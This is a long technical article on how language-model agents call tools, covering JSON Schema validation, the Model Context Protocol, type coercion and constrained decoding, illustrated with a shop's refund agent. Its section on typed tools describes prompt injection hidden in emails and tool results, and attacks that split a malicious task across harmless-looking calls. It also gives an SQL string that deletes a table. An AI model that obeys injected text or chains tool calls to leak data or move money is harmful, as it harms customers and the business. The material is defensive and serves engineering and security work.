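# Tool calls by language-model agents: schemas, validation, errors and reversible actions

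## How a language model calls a tool

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It has no access of its own to an order database, a mailbox or a bank account. To let a model act on such systems, developers give it descriptions of tools, which are functions that another program can run. When the model needs a tool, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, reads the request, calls the function and returns the result to the model as more text. Developers also call this process "function calling" or "tool use". A language-model agent is a model that works this way over many steps, using each result to choose the next call.

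For example, an online shop might use a support agent with five tools. Customers write to the agent about parcels that are late, broken or going to an old address.

| Tool | Arguments | What happens when the harness runs the call |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | order number | Returns the order's contents, price, address and status |
| `set_delivery_address` | order number, new address | Overwrites the address on the order |
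| `issue_refund` | order number, amount, reason | Sends money back to the customer's card |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, body | Sends a message from the shop's account |
| `run_sql` | a query, as free text | Runs the query on the shop's database |

The first tool only reads data. The next three have side effects, which are changes outside the model's context (the text it is given when it generates). A call with a side effect is a mutating call. `run_sql` can either read or mutate, depending on the query it is given in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query starting with `SELECT` usually fetches rows, while one starting with `DELETE` removes them.

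The tools in this set are ordinary. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced the feature to the company's models, gave `send_email` and `sql_query` as examples. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the current guide for developers, lists refunds for lost orders.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order A-10482 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness sends the model a request containing the customer's message and the definitions of all five tools.

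The model receives those definitions as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template used for Claude models, which begins with a sentence telling the model that it has tools, followed by the definitions and then the developer's own instructions. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax it has trained its models on. The definitions therefore take up room and cost money. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the fixed part of the instructions as 286 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for Claude Opus 5.5, and the definitions add to that. OpenAI suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and offers a search tool that loads others when the model needs them.

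The model may now answer in prose, write one call, or write several at once. Nothing in the context gives the price of the lamp, so a sensible first output is a call to `get_order`. Software on the provider's side extracts the call from the raw text. Anthropic's template includes a warning to the model that its output "is parsed with regular expressions", which are patterns matched against the text. The harness then receives an object with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier for the call.

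Next the harness looks up the function by name and runs it with the arguments. It then sends the model a second request containing the conversation so far, the model's call and the result, which is labelled with the call's identifier so that it can be matched to the call. The model now has the price in its context and can write a call to `issue_refund`. The harness runs that call and sends back the result, and the model writes a reply to the customer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the procedure as a loop in which the harness runs the tool and continues the conversation for as long as the response stops for a tool call. The loop also ends when the model hits a length limit or refuses, so the harness cannot assume the job is done when the loop ends.

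Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Aalto University's course *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* teaches the same division of labour, in which the model selects a tool and the application inspects the request, validates it and executes it. The application is ordinary code, and it can check a refund call, hold it or discard it before any money moves. If it discards the call, the customer gets no money, even if the model then writes "I have refunded your order."

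The separation also means that the model receives only a tool's definition and results, not the code behind it. If the refund function returns "ok" before the bank has accepted the payment, nothing in the model's context will show that the payment is still pending unless a later call checks its status.

Some tools run on the provider's machines instead of the developer's. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and sandboxed code on its own servers, and may go through several rounds of tool calls before the developer's application gets a response. A program still runs these tools, not the model itself. Anthropic says most tool calls go to functions that developers have written themselves.

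### A definition and a call in full

Both the definition and the call use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values inside braces. A complete definition of the refund tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds money to the card that paid for an order. Use it only after get_order has confirmed the order and the price paid. It does not cancel a delivery and does not notify the customer.",
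  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The order number, e.g. A-10482"
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "The amount to refund, in euro cents"
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "lost", "returned", "other"],
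        "description": "Why the shop is refunding the money"
      },
      "note": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A remark for the accounts department"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

For the broken lamp, which cost 39 euros, the model would write:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
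    "order_id": "A-10482",
    "amount_cents": 3900,
    "reason": "damaged"
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` field holds the tool schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments that the tool accepts. OpenAI puts the schema under `parameters`, and Anthropic puts it under `input_schema`. It is written in JSON Schema, an open standard for describing JSON documents. As JSON Schema's *Creating your first schema* explains, a program called a validator checks whether a document fits a schema. An empty schema allows any document, and each keyword added to it narrows what it allows.

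`type` specifies the kind of value allowed. The outermost `type` requires an object, which is a set of named fields. `properties` lists those fields and gives each one its own schema. In these inner schemas, `type` requires text for `order_id` and a whole number for `amount_cents`, so the string "39 euros" would fail as an amount. `minimum` rules out zero and negative amounts.

A field in that list is optional unless `required` names it, according to JSON Schema's reference page *object*, so the call above passes without a `note`. A `note` with the value `null` would fail, because JSON treats `null` as a separate type, not as a missing field. Unknown fields are also allowed by default, so `"currency": "USD"` would pass if the last line of the schema did not set `additionalProperties` to `false`. `enum` limits a field to what JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* calls "a finite set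 of acceptable values", so the model can use "damaged" but a call with "broken" fails.

A call whose tool name, fields and value types satisfy the schema is schema-valid. It can be schema-valid and still name the wrong order.

The `description` fields add no constraints and validators ignore them, but they may affect the model's tool use more than anything else in the definition. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool, covering when to use it and what it does not return. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the text that the model gets. A model will often follow the advice in the refund tool's description to call `get_order` first, but ignoring that advice does not make a call invalid under the schema.

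The definition of `run_sql` is much shorter, with one required field, `query`, of type string. Every SQL statement is a string, so the schema accepts both a harmless lookup and a statement that empties a table. OpenAI also lets developers define "custom tools" without a schema, which take any text unless the developer adds an optional grammar to restrict it.

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the customer opened the chat from the page of order A-10482, the harness can supply the order number and the schema can omit `order_id`, so the model can't mistype it. Providers can also force the model's output to fit a schema during generation, a technique they call structured outputs.

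### From function calling to the Model Context Protocol

OpenAI announced function calling on 13 June 2023, for versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that it had fine-tuned (trained further) to detect when a request needed a function and to answer with matching JSON. Developers described their functions in JSON Schema from the start. In *OpenAI*, a note posted the same day, the programmer Simon Willison called the feature effectively an implementation of ReAct, an earlier pattern in which a model alternates between written reasoning and requests for actions. The new models formatted these requests more reliably. OpenAI also warned that text in a tool's output can instruct the model to do things nobody intended, which is still a risk. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user to confirm before the model sends an email or makes a purchase.

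Function calling defined how a model requests a tool, but developers still had to write a connection to each outside system, and write it again for each new application. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) offered a common standard for these connections. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol, MCP for short, at Anthropic, which released it as open source with ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive, Slack and Postgres.

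The *Architecture* (2026) page of the Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application, which in the shop's case is the harness. It keeps the conversation, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. Clients are connectors inside the host, each of which communicates with exactly one server. In everyday use "client" often means the whole application, as it does in Anthropic's own announcement.

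The shop might connect to a payment company's server for `issue_refund`, a mail provider's server for `send_email`, and its own server for the other three tools. The host keeps the full conversation, and no server has access to another. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also separates the information needed to decide on a refund properly. The payment server stores the amount the customer paid for order A-10482, while only the host has the message about the broken lamp.

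*Tools*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification, defines the messages for listing and calling tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions in the format of the refund example. The host puts them in the model's context. When the model writes a call, the client sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the function and returns the result. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so a host connected to two servers that each have a tool called `search` should add a prefix to tell them apart. Definitions can also include tool annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour. According to the overview in the official Model Context Protocol documentation, the standard covers only the exchange of context, so it doesn't specify how the host prompts its model.

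The current revision, the fifth, dates from 28 July 2026. McCaffrey (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, called it the largest update since launch. The first revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024) described a "stateful session protocol", in which client and server opened a session and kept it open. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) explain in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that the new version drops the session and the opening handshake. Every request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it.

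A server can therefore no longer rely on the connection to link one tool call to the next. For a shopping basket, for example, the specification recommends that the first call create the basket and return a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model copies into each later call. Because the handle is text in the model's context, the model can use it across tools but can also get it wrong. For this reason, the specification tells servers that can identify the caller to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket.

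The revision also changed how a server requests input during a call, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. The server now returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client resends the original call with the input attached.

The protocol has spread widely. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building clients and servers, though automated builds download the same kits repeatedly, so the number of developers must be far smaller. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the directory available to Claude's users. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and further ones should follow every six months (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

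## What a tool schema can and cannot rule out

A correct tool call meets five conditions: it parses as JSON, it satisfies the tool schema, its values refer to things that exist, the caller is allowed to make it, and it does what the user wanted. For each condition, the table gives an `issue_refund` call that fails it and the software that can catch the failure.

| Level | A refund call that fails there | What can catch it |
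|---|---|---|
| Parses | The closing brace is missing | Any JSON parser |
| Schema-valid | `amount_cents` is `"39 euros"` | A validator that has the tool schema |
| Refers to real things | The order number is A-10842, and the shop has no such order | A lookup in the order database |
| Authorised | The order belongs to another customer | The server, if it has the customer's identity and the shop's refund rules |
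| Wanted | The customer was hoping for a new lamp | The customer; software can only ask |

The correct call, for 3900 cents on order A-10482, passes all five. Parsing and schema validation need only the call and the schema, so they can run in the harness, at a gateway or on the server. A program has to query the shop's records to find out whether A-10482 exists.

Authorisation is harder, because the payment server receives the request from the shop, which is allowed to refund any order. The refund depends on what the customer in the chat is entitled to, so the harness has to establish who the customer is and pass on that identity. An order number isn't enough, because it only identifies the order. The shop's own rules also belong at this level, such as a time limit on returns or a ban on refunding more than the customer paid.

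Even an authorised refund may be a mistake. A customer who writes "the lamp arrived broken, can you sort this out?" may want a replacement instead, and no database records which they would prefer.

### What each keyword excludes

The refund schema can be tighter than the version shown earlier. This one leaves out the descriptions and adds a pattern, an upper bound and a conditional rule:

```json
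{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 },
    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "lost", "returned", "other"] },
    "note": { "type": "string", "minLength": 10 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if": {
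    "properties": { "reason": { "const": "other" } },
    "required": ["reason"]
  },
  "then": { "required": ["note"] }
}
```

The `pattern` keyword tests a string against a regular expression. For example, `^A-[0-9]{5}$` accepts "A-10482" but rejects "10482", "order A-10482" and a customer's name typed into the wrong field. Without `^` and `$`, it would also accept "order A-10482", because JSON Schema allows a match anywhere in the string.

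The new upper bound excludes any refund above 500 euros. If the model adds two zeros to the lamp's price of 39 euros, the call fails, but if it adds only one, the call passes and the customer gets 390 euros.

An `enum` tells the model which values the tool accepts, as well as excluding all others. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a people-search service whose `department` field accepted at least 18 terms, but whose description included only one example, "executive". The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts, and each time the service returned a success code and no results. When the researchers put the accepted terms in an `enum`, the failures fell to 0 of 89.

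In a wider test against 27 vendors, Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered values and excluded those that the server interpreted correctly. All 111 altered values produced an error when the schema stated the constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the description stated it. A gateway's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the result depends on having a validator in front of the service. The researchers disclose an affiliation with the company that owns the gateway.

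An incomplete `enum` can lead a model to send the wrong value. A car-listing service in the same study described a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible listings of the wrong kind. The refund schema includes "other" so that a model does not have to pick a false reason when the real one is not listed.

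Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` rules out fields that the tool does not define. If a model adds `"dry_run": true` to a refund call, expecting a simulation, a tool that ignores unknown fields will send the money. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found that 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned a success code with the count for the whole unfiltered collection, up to 691 times too large. In a further test on nine real APIs, they changed one filter name in the documentation, and agents answered wrongly 89.8% of the time. The error rate fell to 21.0% when the harness rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list.

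Conditional rules make one field depend on another. In the refund schema, `if` and `then` require a note of at least ten characters when the reason is "other". Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, describes a bank transfer tool that requires a compliance code for any amount above 10,000 dollars. Its schema also uses `oneOf` to make each call match exactly one of two forms, an internal transfer or a wire transfer, so that the model cannot mix their fields. Because the two forms define their fields in separate subschemas, the outer schema uses `unevaluatedProperties` to reject undefined fields. `additionalProperties` would also reject the legitimate fields, because it allows only those defined alongside it.

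Few interfaces use these keywords much. Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions and found an `enum` on 7.5% of them and at least one checkable constraint beyond the basic type on 15.2%. MCP tools also often put rules in prose. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and classed 77% of their parameter descriptions as containing operational constraints, though a description may repeat what the schema already enforces.

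Tool schemas are rarely broken, but a valid schema can still be very permissive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports no fatal schema violation among 2,766 tools from randomly drawn servers.

### Rules that depend on the database

The most useful rule for `issue_refund` is that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid, but JSON Schema cannot express it. Its keywords compare a value with constants written in the schema, and the validator has only the schema and the call, neither of which contains the price of order A-10482. The standard keywords also cannot compare two fields of the same call, for example to require that a start date come before an end date.

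Adding a `paid_cents` argument would not help, because the model would then supply both the refund and the limit on it.

A harness could come closer to enforcing the refund limit by rewriting the schema during the conversation. Once `get_order` has returned the price, the harness could set `maximum` to 3900. But if a colleague in the shop then refunds 10 euros by hand, the correct limit drops to 2900 and the schema is out of date. Two calls made at the same moment could also both pass, even if their total exceeds the limit. The server can enforce the limit reliably by checking it in the same database transaction that records the refund.

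The compliance code in Caldeira's example has a related weakness. The schema includes the fixed code it requires, so any model that reads the schema can copy it. The code therefore shows that the call has the right form, but not that anyone approved the transfer. Caldeira calls the code a placeholder and says a production server would have to verify the approval itself. The demonstration also keeps a check in the bank's ledger, which refused the illegal transfer whether or not the schema contained the rule. Including the rule in the schema exposed the mistake earlier and produced a clearer message.

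### MCP adopts the full JSON Schema vocabulary

Until 2026, MCP had no proper place for a rule like the one about notes. Its definition of `inputSchema` listed three top-level keywords: `type`, `properties` and `required`. Developers could put an `enum` or a `minimum` on a single field inside `properties`, but they usually put rules that connected fields in the description or the server's code.

*SEP-2106* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed extending tool schemas to all of JSON Schema 2020-12, the version of the standard that MCP uses by default. The July revision includes this change, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists as minor. An input schema must still describe an object, since arguments always have names, but it may otherwise use any keyword, including `oneOf`, `anyOf`, `allOf`, `not` and `if`/`then`/`else`. Definitions can also share parts through `$defs` and `$ref`,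 which points to a schema fragment stored elsewhere.

Output schemas became even less restricted. A tool can now return any JSON value as structured data, including a plain list, which it previously had to wrap in an object. McBride and Hungerford point to FastMCP, a popular Python kit for building servers, whose developers had written special code to wrap and unwrap such values. One resulting bug disabled every tool on a server.

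The larger vocabulary creates new risks, because a host often receives schemas from servers it does not control. A `$ref` can contain a web address, and if the host fetched it automatically, a hostile server could make the host request pages inside the company's network. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore forbids automatic fetching. Software may offer fetching as an option, off by default, and should then restrict it to approved hosts or at least block private network addresses. If a reference stays unresolved, the validator should reject the schema rather than accept any value for the missing part.

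Combined rules can also be slow to check. Validating deeply nested `anyOf` and `allOf` branches could take long enough to block other work, so the specification recommends limiting depth, the number of subschemas or validation time. Implementers choose the limits, so one client may reject a complicated schema that another accepts.

McBride and Hungerford warn that older clients may fail to handle an input schema with the new keywords, or may reject a result that is not an object. A server that returns a list must also send it as text for these clients. The shop's server should keep checking the note rule in its own code, because it cannot count on every client to apply the schema.

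### Do typed tools limit the harm an agent can do?

A tool schema can guarantee a limit on the harm a confused or tricked model does only if every effect passes through a typed tool, the types are narrow, and the permitted calls are harmless in any order and number. For example, if the model can move money only through `issue_refund`, and the schema caps each refund at 500 euros, the shop can still lose more than that if the model issues several refunds.

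Shi, He and colleagues (2025) base the defence in *Progent* on the premise that all of an agent's external effects occur through tool calls. In the shop, this is true except for the agent's reply, which reaches the customer without a tool call and can promise a refund or give bad advice. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output from their scope. They also note that their system, when it runs as a separate proxy, cannot protect tools built into the agent.

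The need for narrow types is a bigger problem, because many useful tools take free text. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql` whose `query` is a plain string, like the one in `run_sql`. Requiring the string to start with `SELECT` would not make it safe, because `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders` also starts that way and empties the table if the database accepts several statements at once. A shell tool, which runs commands on a computer, allows even more. Its schema may be a single string field, and a command in that field can start any program the account is allowed to run. If the payment password is on the same machine, a shell command can issue refunds without going through `issue_refund` and its 500-euro cap.

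Checks on parameter names also cannot detect what is inside a string. Dip and colleagues report that their parameter check misses filters written inside a query. In the biomedical database NCBI, one of the services they tested, the correct way to restrict a search to humans is to write `human[orgn]` in the search text.

A developer can replace the broad tool with narrow ones. If the support agent uses `run_sql` mostly to find a customer's recent orders, a `list_orders` tool that takes a customer number and a date range can handle those lookups. The developer loses flexibility, since every new question may need a new tool.

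Database permissions can limit what a query does after it passes the schema. The shop can connect `run_sql` through an account that can read two tables but write to none. The database then refuses a `DELETE` however the model phrases it. The account could still read every customer's address in those tables unless the shop also restricts the rows.

A policy can also restrict a call's arguments. Shi and colleagues place a check between the agent and its tools that blocks any call not allowed by a list of rules written in JSON Schema. A rule might permit `send_email` only to the address of the customer in the chat. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that proves logical relations between rules, then checks whether each change narrows or widens the set of allowed calls. Changes that narrow the set take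 effect at once, but those that widen it need approval. For instance, after `get_order` returns the lamp's price, the policy could be narrowed to one order and a maximum of 3900 cents.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other data that an agent reads, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

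Those runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models resist such attacks better even without the defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without it and 0.5% with it. The main runs also automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user, so they did not test the solver's main safeguard. When a person reviewed the changes, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of changes needed a review.

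*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. It also objects that malicious text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The approval step prevents this only if the approver is paying attention. Shi and colleagues also assume that the user is honest, but the shop's user is a customer who may be lying about the lamp, and rules written from that customer's message would allow the refund. The shop would need its own fixed rules, which the system supports. These would help little with `run_sql`, because a rule can only match the query as text and so has the same problem as `pattern`.

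Tool calls that are narrow and well guarded can still cause harm in combination. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step attacks, includes some that split a malicious task into tool calls that each look harmless. The output of one tool can also become the input of another, which *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists as a typical weakness of chained tools. In the shop, `get_order` may read a customer's address and `send_email` may write to a supplier. Together they can send the address to someone who should not have it. Each of two 3900-cent refunds stays within the price of the lamp, but together they give the customer twice what it cost.

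A schema checks one call at a time, so it cannot catch either case, but a server that keeps a running total can. If refunds are capped at 500 euros each and 40 a day, the agent can lose the shop at most 20,000 euros a day through that tool. Without the daily limit, the 500-euro cap does not limit the total loss. Typed tools do limit harm, but this requires the schema, the account's permissions and the server's totals together.

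### Who has to validate

The Model Context Protocol specification puts the main duty on servers, which must validate all tool inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. This makes sense because a server on the internet may receive calls from clients its developers have never seen, some of which will have skipped their own checks.

Official software development kits (SDKs) do much of the validation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* gives the example of a weather tool that takes a two-letter state code. If the model sends "California", the SDK rejects the call before the tool's code runs. The developer writes one schema, and the SDK uses it both to describe the tool to the model and to check the arguments.

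*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two official kits with the protocol's specification and confirmed 13 unenforced requirements in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. The Python kit accepted 1001.0 in a field whose value must be between 0 and 1. Most of the other gaps concerned formats, such as text that should have been a valid web address. Both kits had passed the official conformance tests because those tests mainly send valid input.

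These findings show how a limit can be lost when a kit translates a schema into its own data types. They concern the protocol's own messages, so they do not show that the kits accept invalid refund amounts. A developer can test for this by sending the refund tool an amount of 50,001 cents and checking whether the server rejects it.

A failure in validation code can also crash the server. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53366*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a malformed request could crash servers built on the Python kit before version 1.9.4, and some stayed down until someone restarted them.

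A tool can declare an output schema for its results. If it does, the server must return data that fits the schema, and the client should check the data before passing it to the model. For `get_order`, an output schema could require `paid_cents` to be a whole number and `status` to be one of five words. Code in the harness could then use the price directly, and the model would not have to guess whether "39" means euros or cents. A result with a missing price would fail the check before the model could base a refund on it.

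Only 234 of the 1,856 tools (about 13%) in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* declared an output schema. Wider use of output schemas would help more with malformed results than with false ones. Dip and colleagues tried checks learned from earlier correct responses, including the type and presence of each field. These checks flagged 3.5% of runs with a silently wrong count and 6.2% of runs with no fault. They missed most wrong counts because a wrong number has the same type as a right one. Their more effective check sent extra queries to test whether the records that match a filter and those that don't add up to the total without the filter.

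### When software converts a wrong type

Validators differ in how they handle a value of the wrong type. If a model sends the string `"3900"` where the schema requires the number 3900, a validator can reject the call or convert the value to a number (type coercion). The Python library Pydantic converts by default, according to its *Strict Mode* documentation, and raises an error only if the developer turns strict mode on.

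In *Consider type coercion for tool arguments*, a proposal for MCP's software development kits, domdomegg makes a reasonable case for converting arguments to the type the schema requires. Models occasionally write numbers as strings, and validators then reject requests whose meaning is clear. Without a common solution, each server's developers have to write their own workaround or accept the failures.

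Converting an argument from one type to another can lose information. In *Parameter Type Coercion Ignores str Type Annotations*, a FastMCP bug report, a user describes a task identifier beginning `58aa9efd` that reached the tool as "58". Another arrived as "3.4e+40" because part of it looked like a number in scientific notation. The tool had declared the field as a string, and each damaged value was still a string, so a type check would have passed it. The diagnosis is the user's own, but the damaged values are enough to show the risk.

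A rejected call usually requires one more attempt, since the model can use the error to correct the value. A bad conversion can produce a valid call that does the wrong thing. If the shop had an order number 58, a refund could go to that order, and a log written after the conversion would not contain the original identifier. Similarly, if the model sends `"39.00"` for `amount_cents` and the software converts it to 39, the customer gets 39 cents.

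For a tool that moves money or changes records, rejecting a value of the wrong type is a safer default than converting it. A developer who wants conversion can allow it only when turning the result back into text gives exactly what the model wrote. This rule accepts `"3900"` and rejects `"39.00"`. Identifiers should stay strings even when they contain only digits, because an order number such as 00482 loses its leading zeros when software treats it as a number.

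## Forcing the model's output to fit the schema

A validator checks a call only after the model has written it. Providers can also apply the schema during generation, so that the model cannot write the string `"3900"` where the schema requires a number. In this technique, called constrained decoding, software excludes at each step any token that would break a given grammar or schema. Providers call it strict mode when it is used for tool calls.

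### Masking tokens step by step

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds some work before the first token and before each pick:

1. A compiler translates the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules describing every text the schema accepts, or into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text symbol by symbol and moves between states.
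2. As the model writes, an engine tracks the state that the text has reached.
3. The engine builds a mask, which marks a token with 1 if some valid text could continue with it and with 0 if none could.
4. It sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The sampler picks a token, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

As a formula, with `x` for the text so far, `p` for the model's probabilities and `m` for the mask:

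```
q(v | x) = m(v) · p(v | x) / α(x)
α(x)     = sum of m(u) · p(u | x) over all tokens u
```

The sampler draws from `q` instead of `p`. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "feasible mass" for α, the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. When α is near 1, the model would probably have produced a valid token anyway.

The table follows a call under the tighter refund schema from the previous section. It assumes an engine that supports all the schema's keywords and writes the fields in order, without spaces.

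| Written so far | Tokens the mask permits | Tokens it removes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | Those that begin `"order_id"` | `"currency"` |
| `{"order_id":"A-` | One to five digits | Letters, a closing quotation mark |
| `… "amount_cents":` | Numbers from 1 upwards | `"`, `-`, `0` |
| `… "amount_cents":3900` | One more digit, or a comma | `.`, `"` |
| `… "reason":"` | Beginnings of the four listed reasons | `broken` |

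Suppose the schema requires the amount to be a number. When the model is about to generate it, it assigns a probability of 60% to the token `39`, 10% to `4` and 30% to a quotation mark, which would begin the string "39 euros". The mask removes the quotation mark, leaving a feasible mass of 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 raises the probability of `39` to about 86% and that of `4` to about 14%.

After `3900` the mask still permits another digit, because 39000 is below the schema's maximum, so masking does not prevent an extra zero.

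*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much choice a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. A choice among four tokens counts as 2 bits, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens counts as 17 bits. In the `query` field of `run_sql`, the mask permits nearly every token at every position.

A grammar for SQL would restrict the query more. OpenAI's custom tools can include a grammar, which OpenAI enforces with an engine called LLGuidance. A grammar that allows only a single `SELECT` on the orders table, with no semicolon, would exclude `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders`. OpenAI advises keeping such grammars simple, because the service may reject complicated ones and the model may produce long, repetitive text that is valid but wrong. The database account still needs its own limits, since the grammar applies only to calls generated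 this way.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

A grammar for JSON works with symbols such as a comma, a quotation mark or a field name, but a model's tokens do not correspond one-to-one with these symbols. One token may contain `,"`, which ends one field and opens the name of the next. *XGrammar* (2024) points out that a token can also contain only part of a character, because many characters take several bytes.

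An engine could permit only tokens that match a single grammar symbol. It would then ban `,"` and make the model write the comma and the quotation mark as separate tokens, even if the model normally writes them as one. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that forcing the model away from its usual tokens in this way can significantly reduce accuracy, and proposed an algorithm that enforces the grammar while interfering with the model's choices as little as possible.

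To handle `,"` correctly, the engine has to check the whole token against the grammar. Vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, and checking them all at every step would slow generation, so engines do much of the checking in advance.

Willard and Louf introduced an influential form of this precomputation in 2023. They converted a regular expression into a finite automaton and listed the permitted tokens for each state, so the engine only had to look up the list during generation. But a finite automaton cannot track unlimited nesting. To match every opening brace with a closing one, an engine needs a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record the structures still open.

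The stack can take infinitely many forms, so no table can cover them all. XGrammar, as described in *XGrammar-2* (2026), sorts tokens in advance into those that are always acceptable at a given point in the grammar, those that never are, and those that depend on context. It then checks only the last group against the stack. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) precomputes which sequences of grammar symbols each token can produce, and ignores sequences that no token can produce.

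These methods still left a cost on busy servers. *Pre³* (2025) measured XGrammar with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model handling 512 requests at once. Latency was 147.64 milliseconds with constraints and 92.23 without, so constraints made it 60% longer. (The paper's own figure of 37.5% is the difference as a share of the longer time.)

Newer engines have reduced this overhead. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into one classifier, which computes the complete mask from a single check of the parser's stack. This method computes masks up to 30 times faster than earlier engines for JSON that follows a schema, and up to 700 times faster for programming languages. Overall, generation is nearly as fast as it is without constraints, though the classifier takes time to prepare.

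Preparing grammars in advance is a particular problem for agents, because their tools can change during a conversation. XGrammar compiles every grammar ahead of time, while *XGrammar-2* addresses grammars that arrive while the system is running. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the grammar gains new rules after the engine has processed part of the output under the old ones.

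### Valid output with the wrong probabilities

A mask permits any token that has at least one valid continuation, even if the model assigns that continuation a very low probability. Masking can therefore change which valid output the model produces.

Suppose a customer wants a refund because a parcel arrived late, but the schema lists only "damaged", "lost", "returned" and "other" as reasons. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to the token `d`, usually as the start of "delivered late", and 0.4 to `other`. Only 1% of its continuations after `d` are valid, all of them spelling "damaged", while 90% are valid after `other`.

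Both tokens can begin a permitted reason, so the mask removes neither and the model picks `d` 60% of the time. It then has to finish the word as "damaged". The model's own distribution over valid outputs is very different:

```
d, then valid:      0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006
other, then valid:  0.4 × 0.90 = 0.360
share of d among valid outputs:  0.006 / 0.366 ≈ 1.6%
```

Masking therefore raises the share of refunds recorded as damage from 1.6% to 60%, and all of these calls match the schema. The probabilities are invented and deliberately extreme, since a model that has the four reasons in its context would normally give "delivered late" much less probability.

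In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings. If the model assigns every five-digit string the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time, so `00000` gets a probability of 1/2.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives the general rule that masking divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the feasible masses along its path. In the late-parcel example, this multiplies the probability of "damaged" by 100 and that of "other" by only 1.1. In a long output, small losses at many steps can add up to a large distortion.

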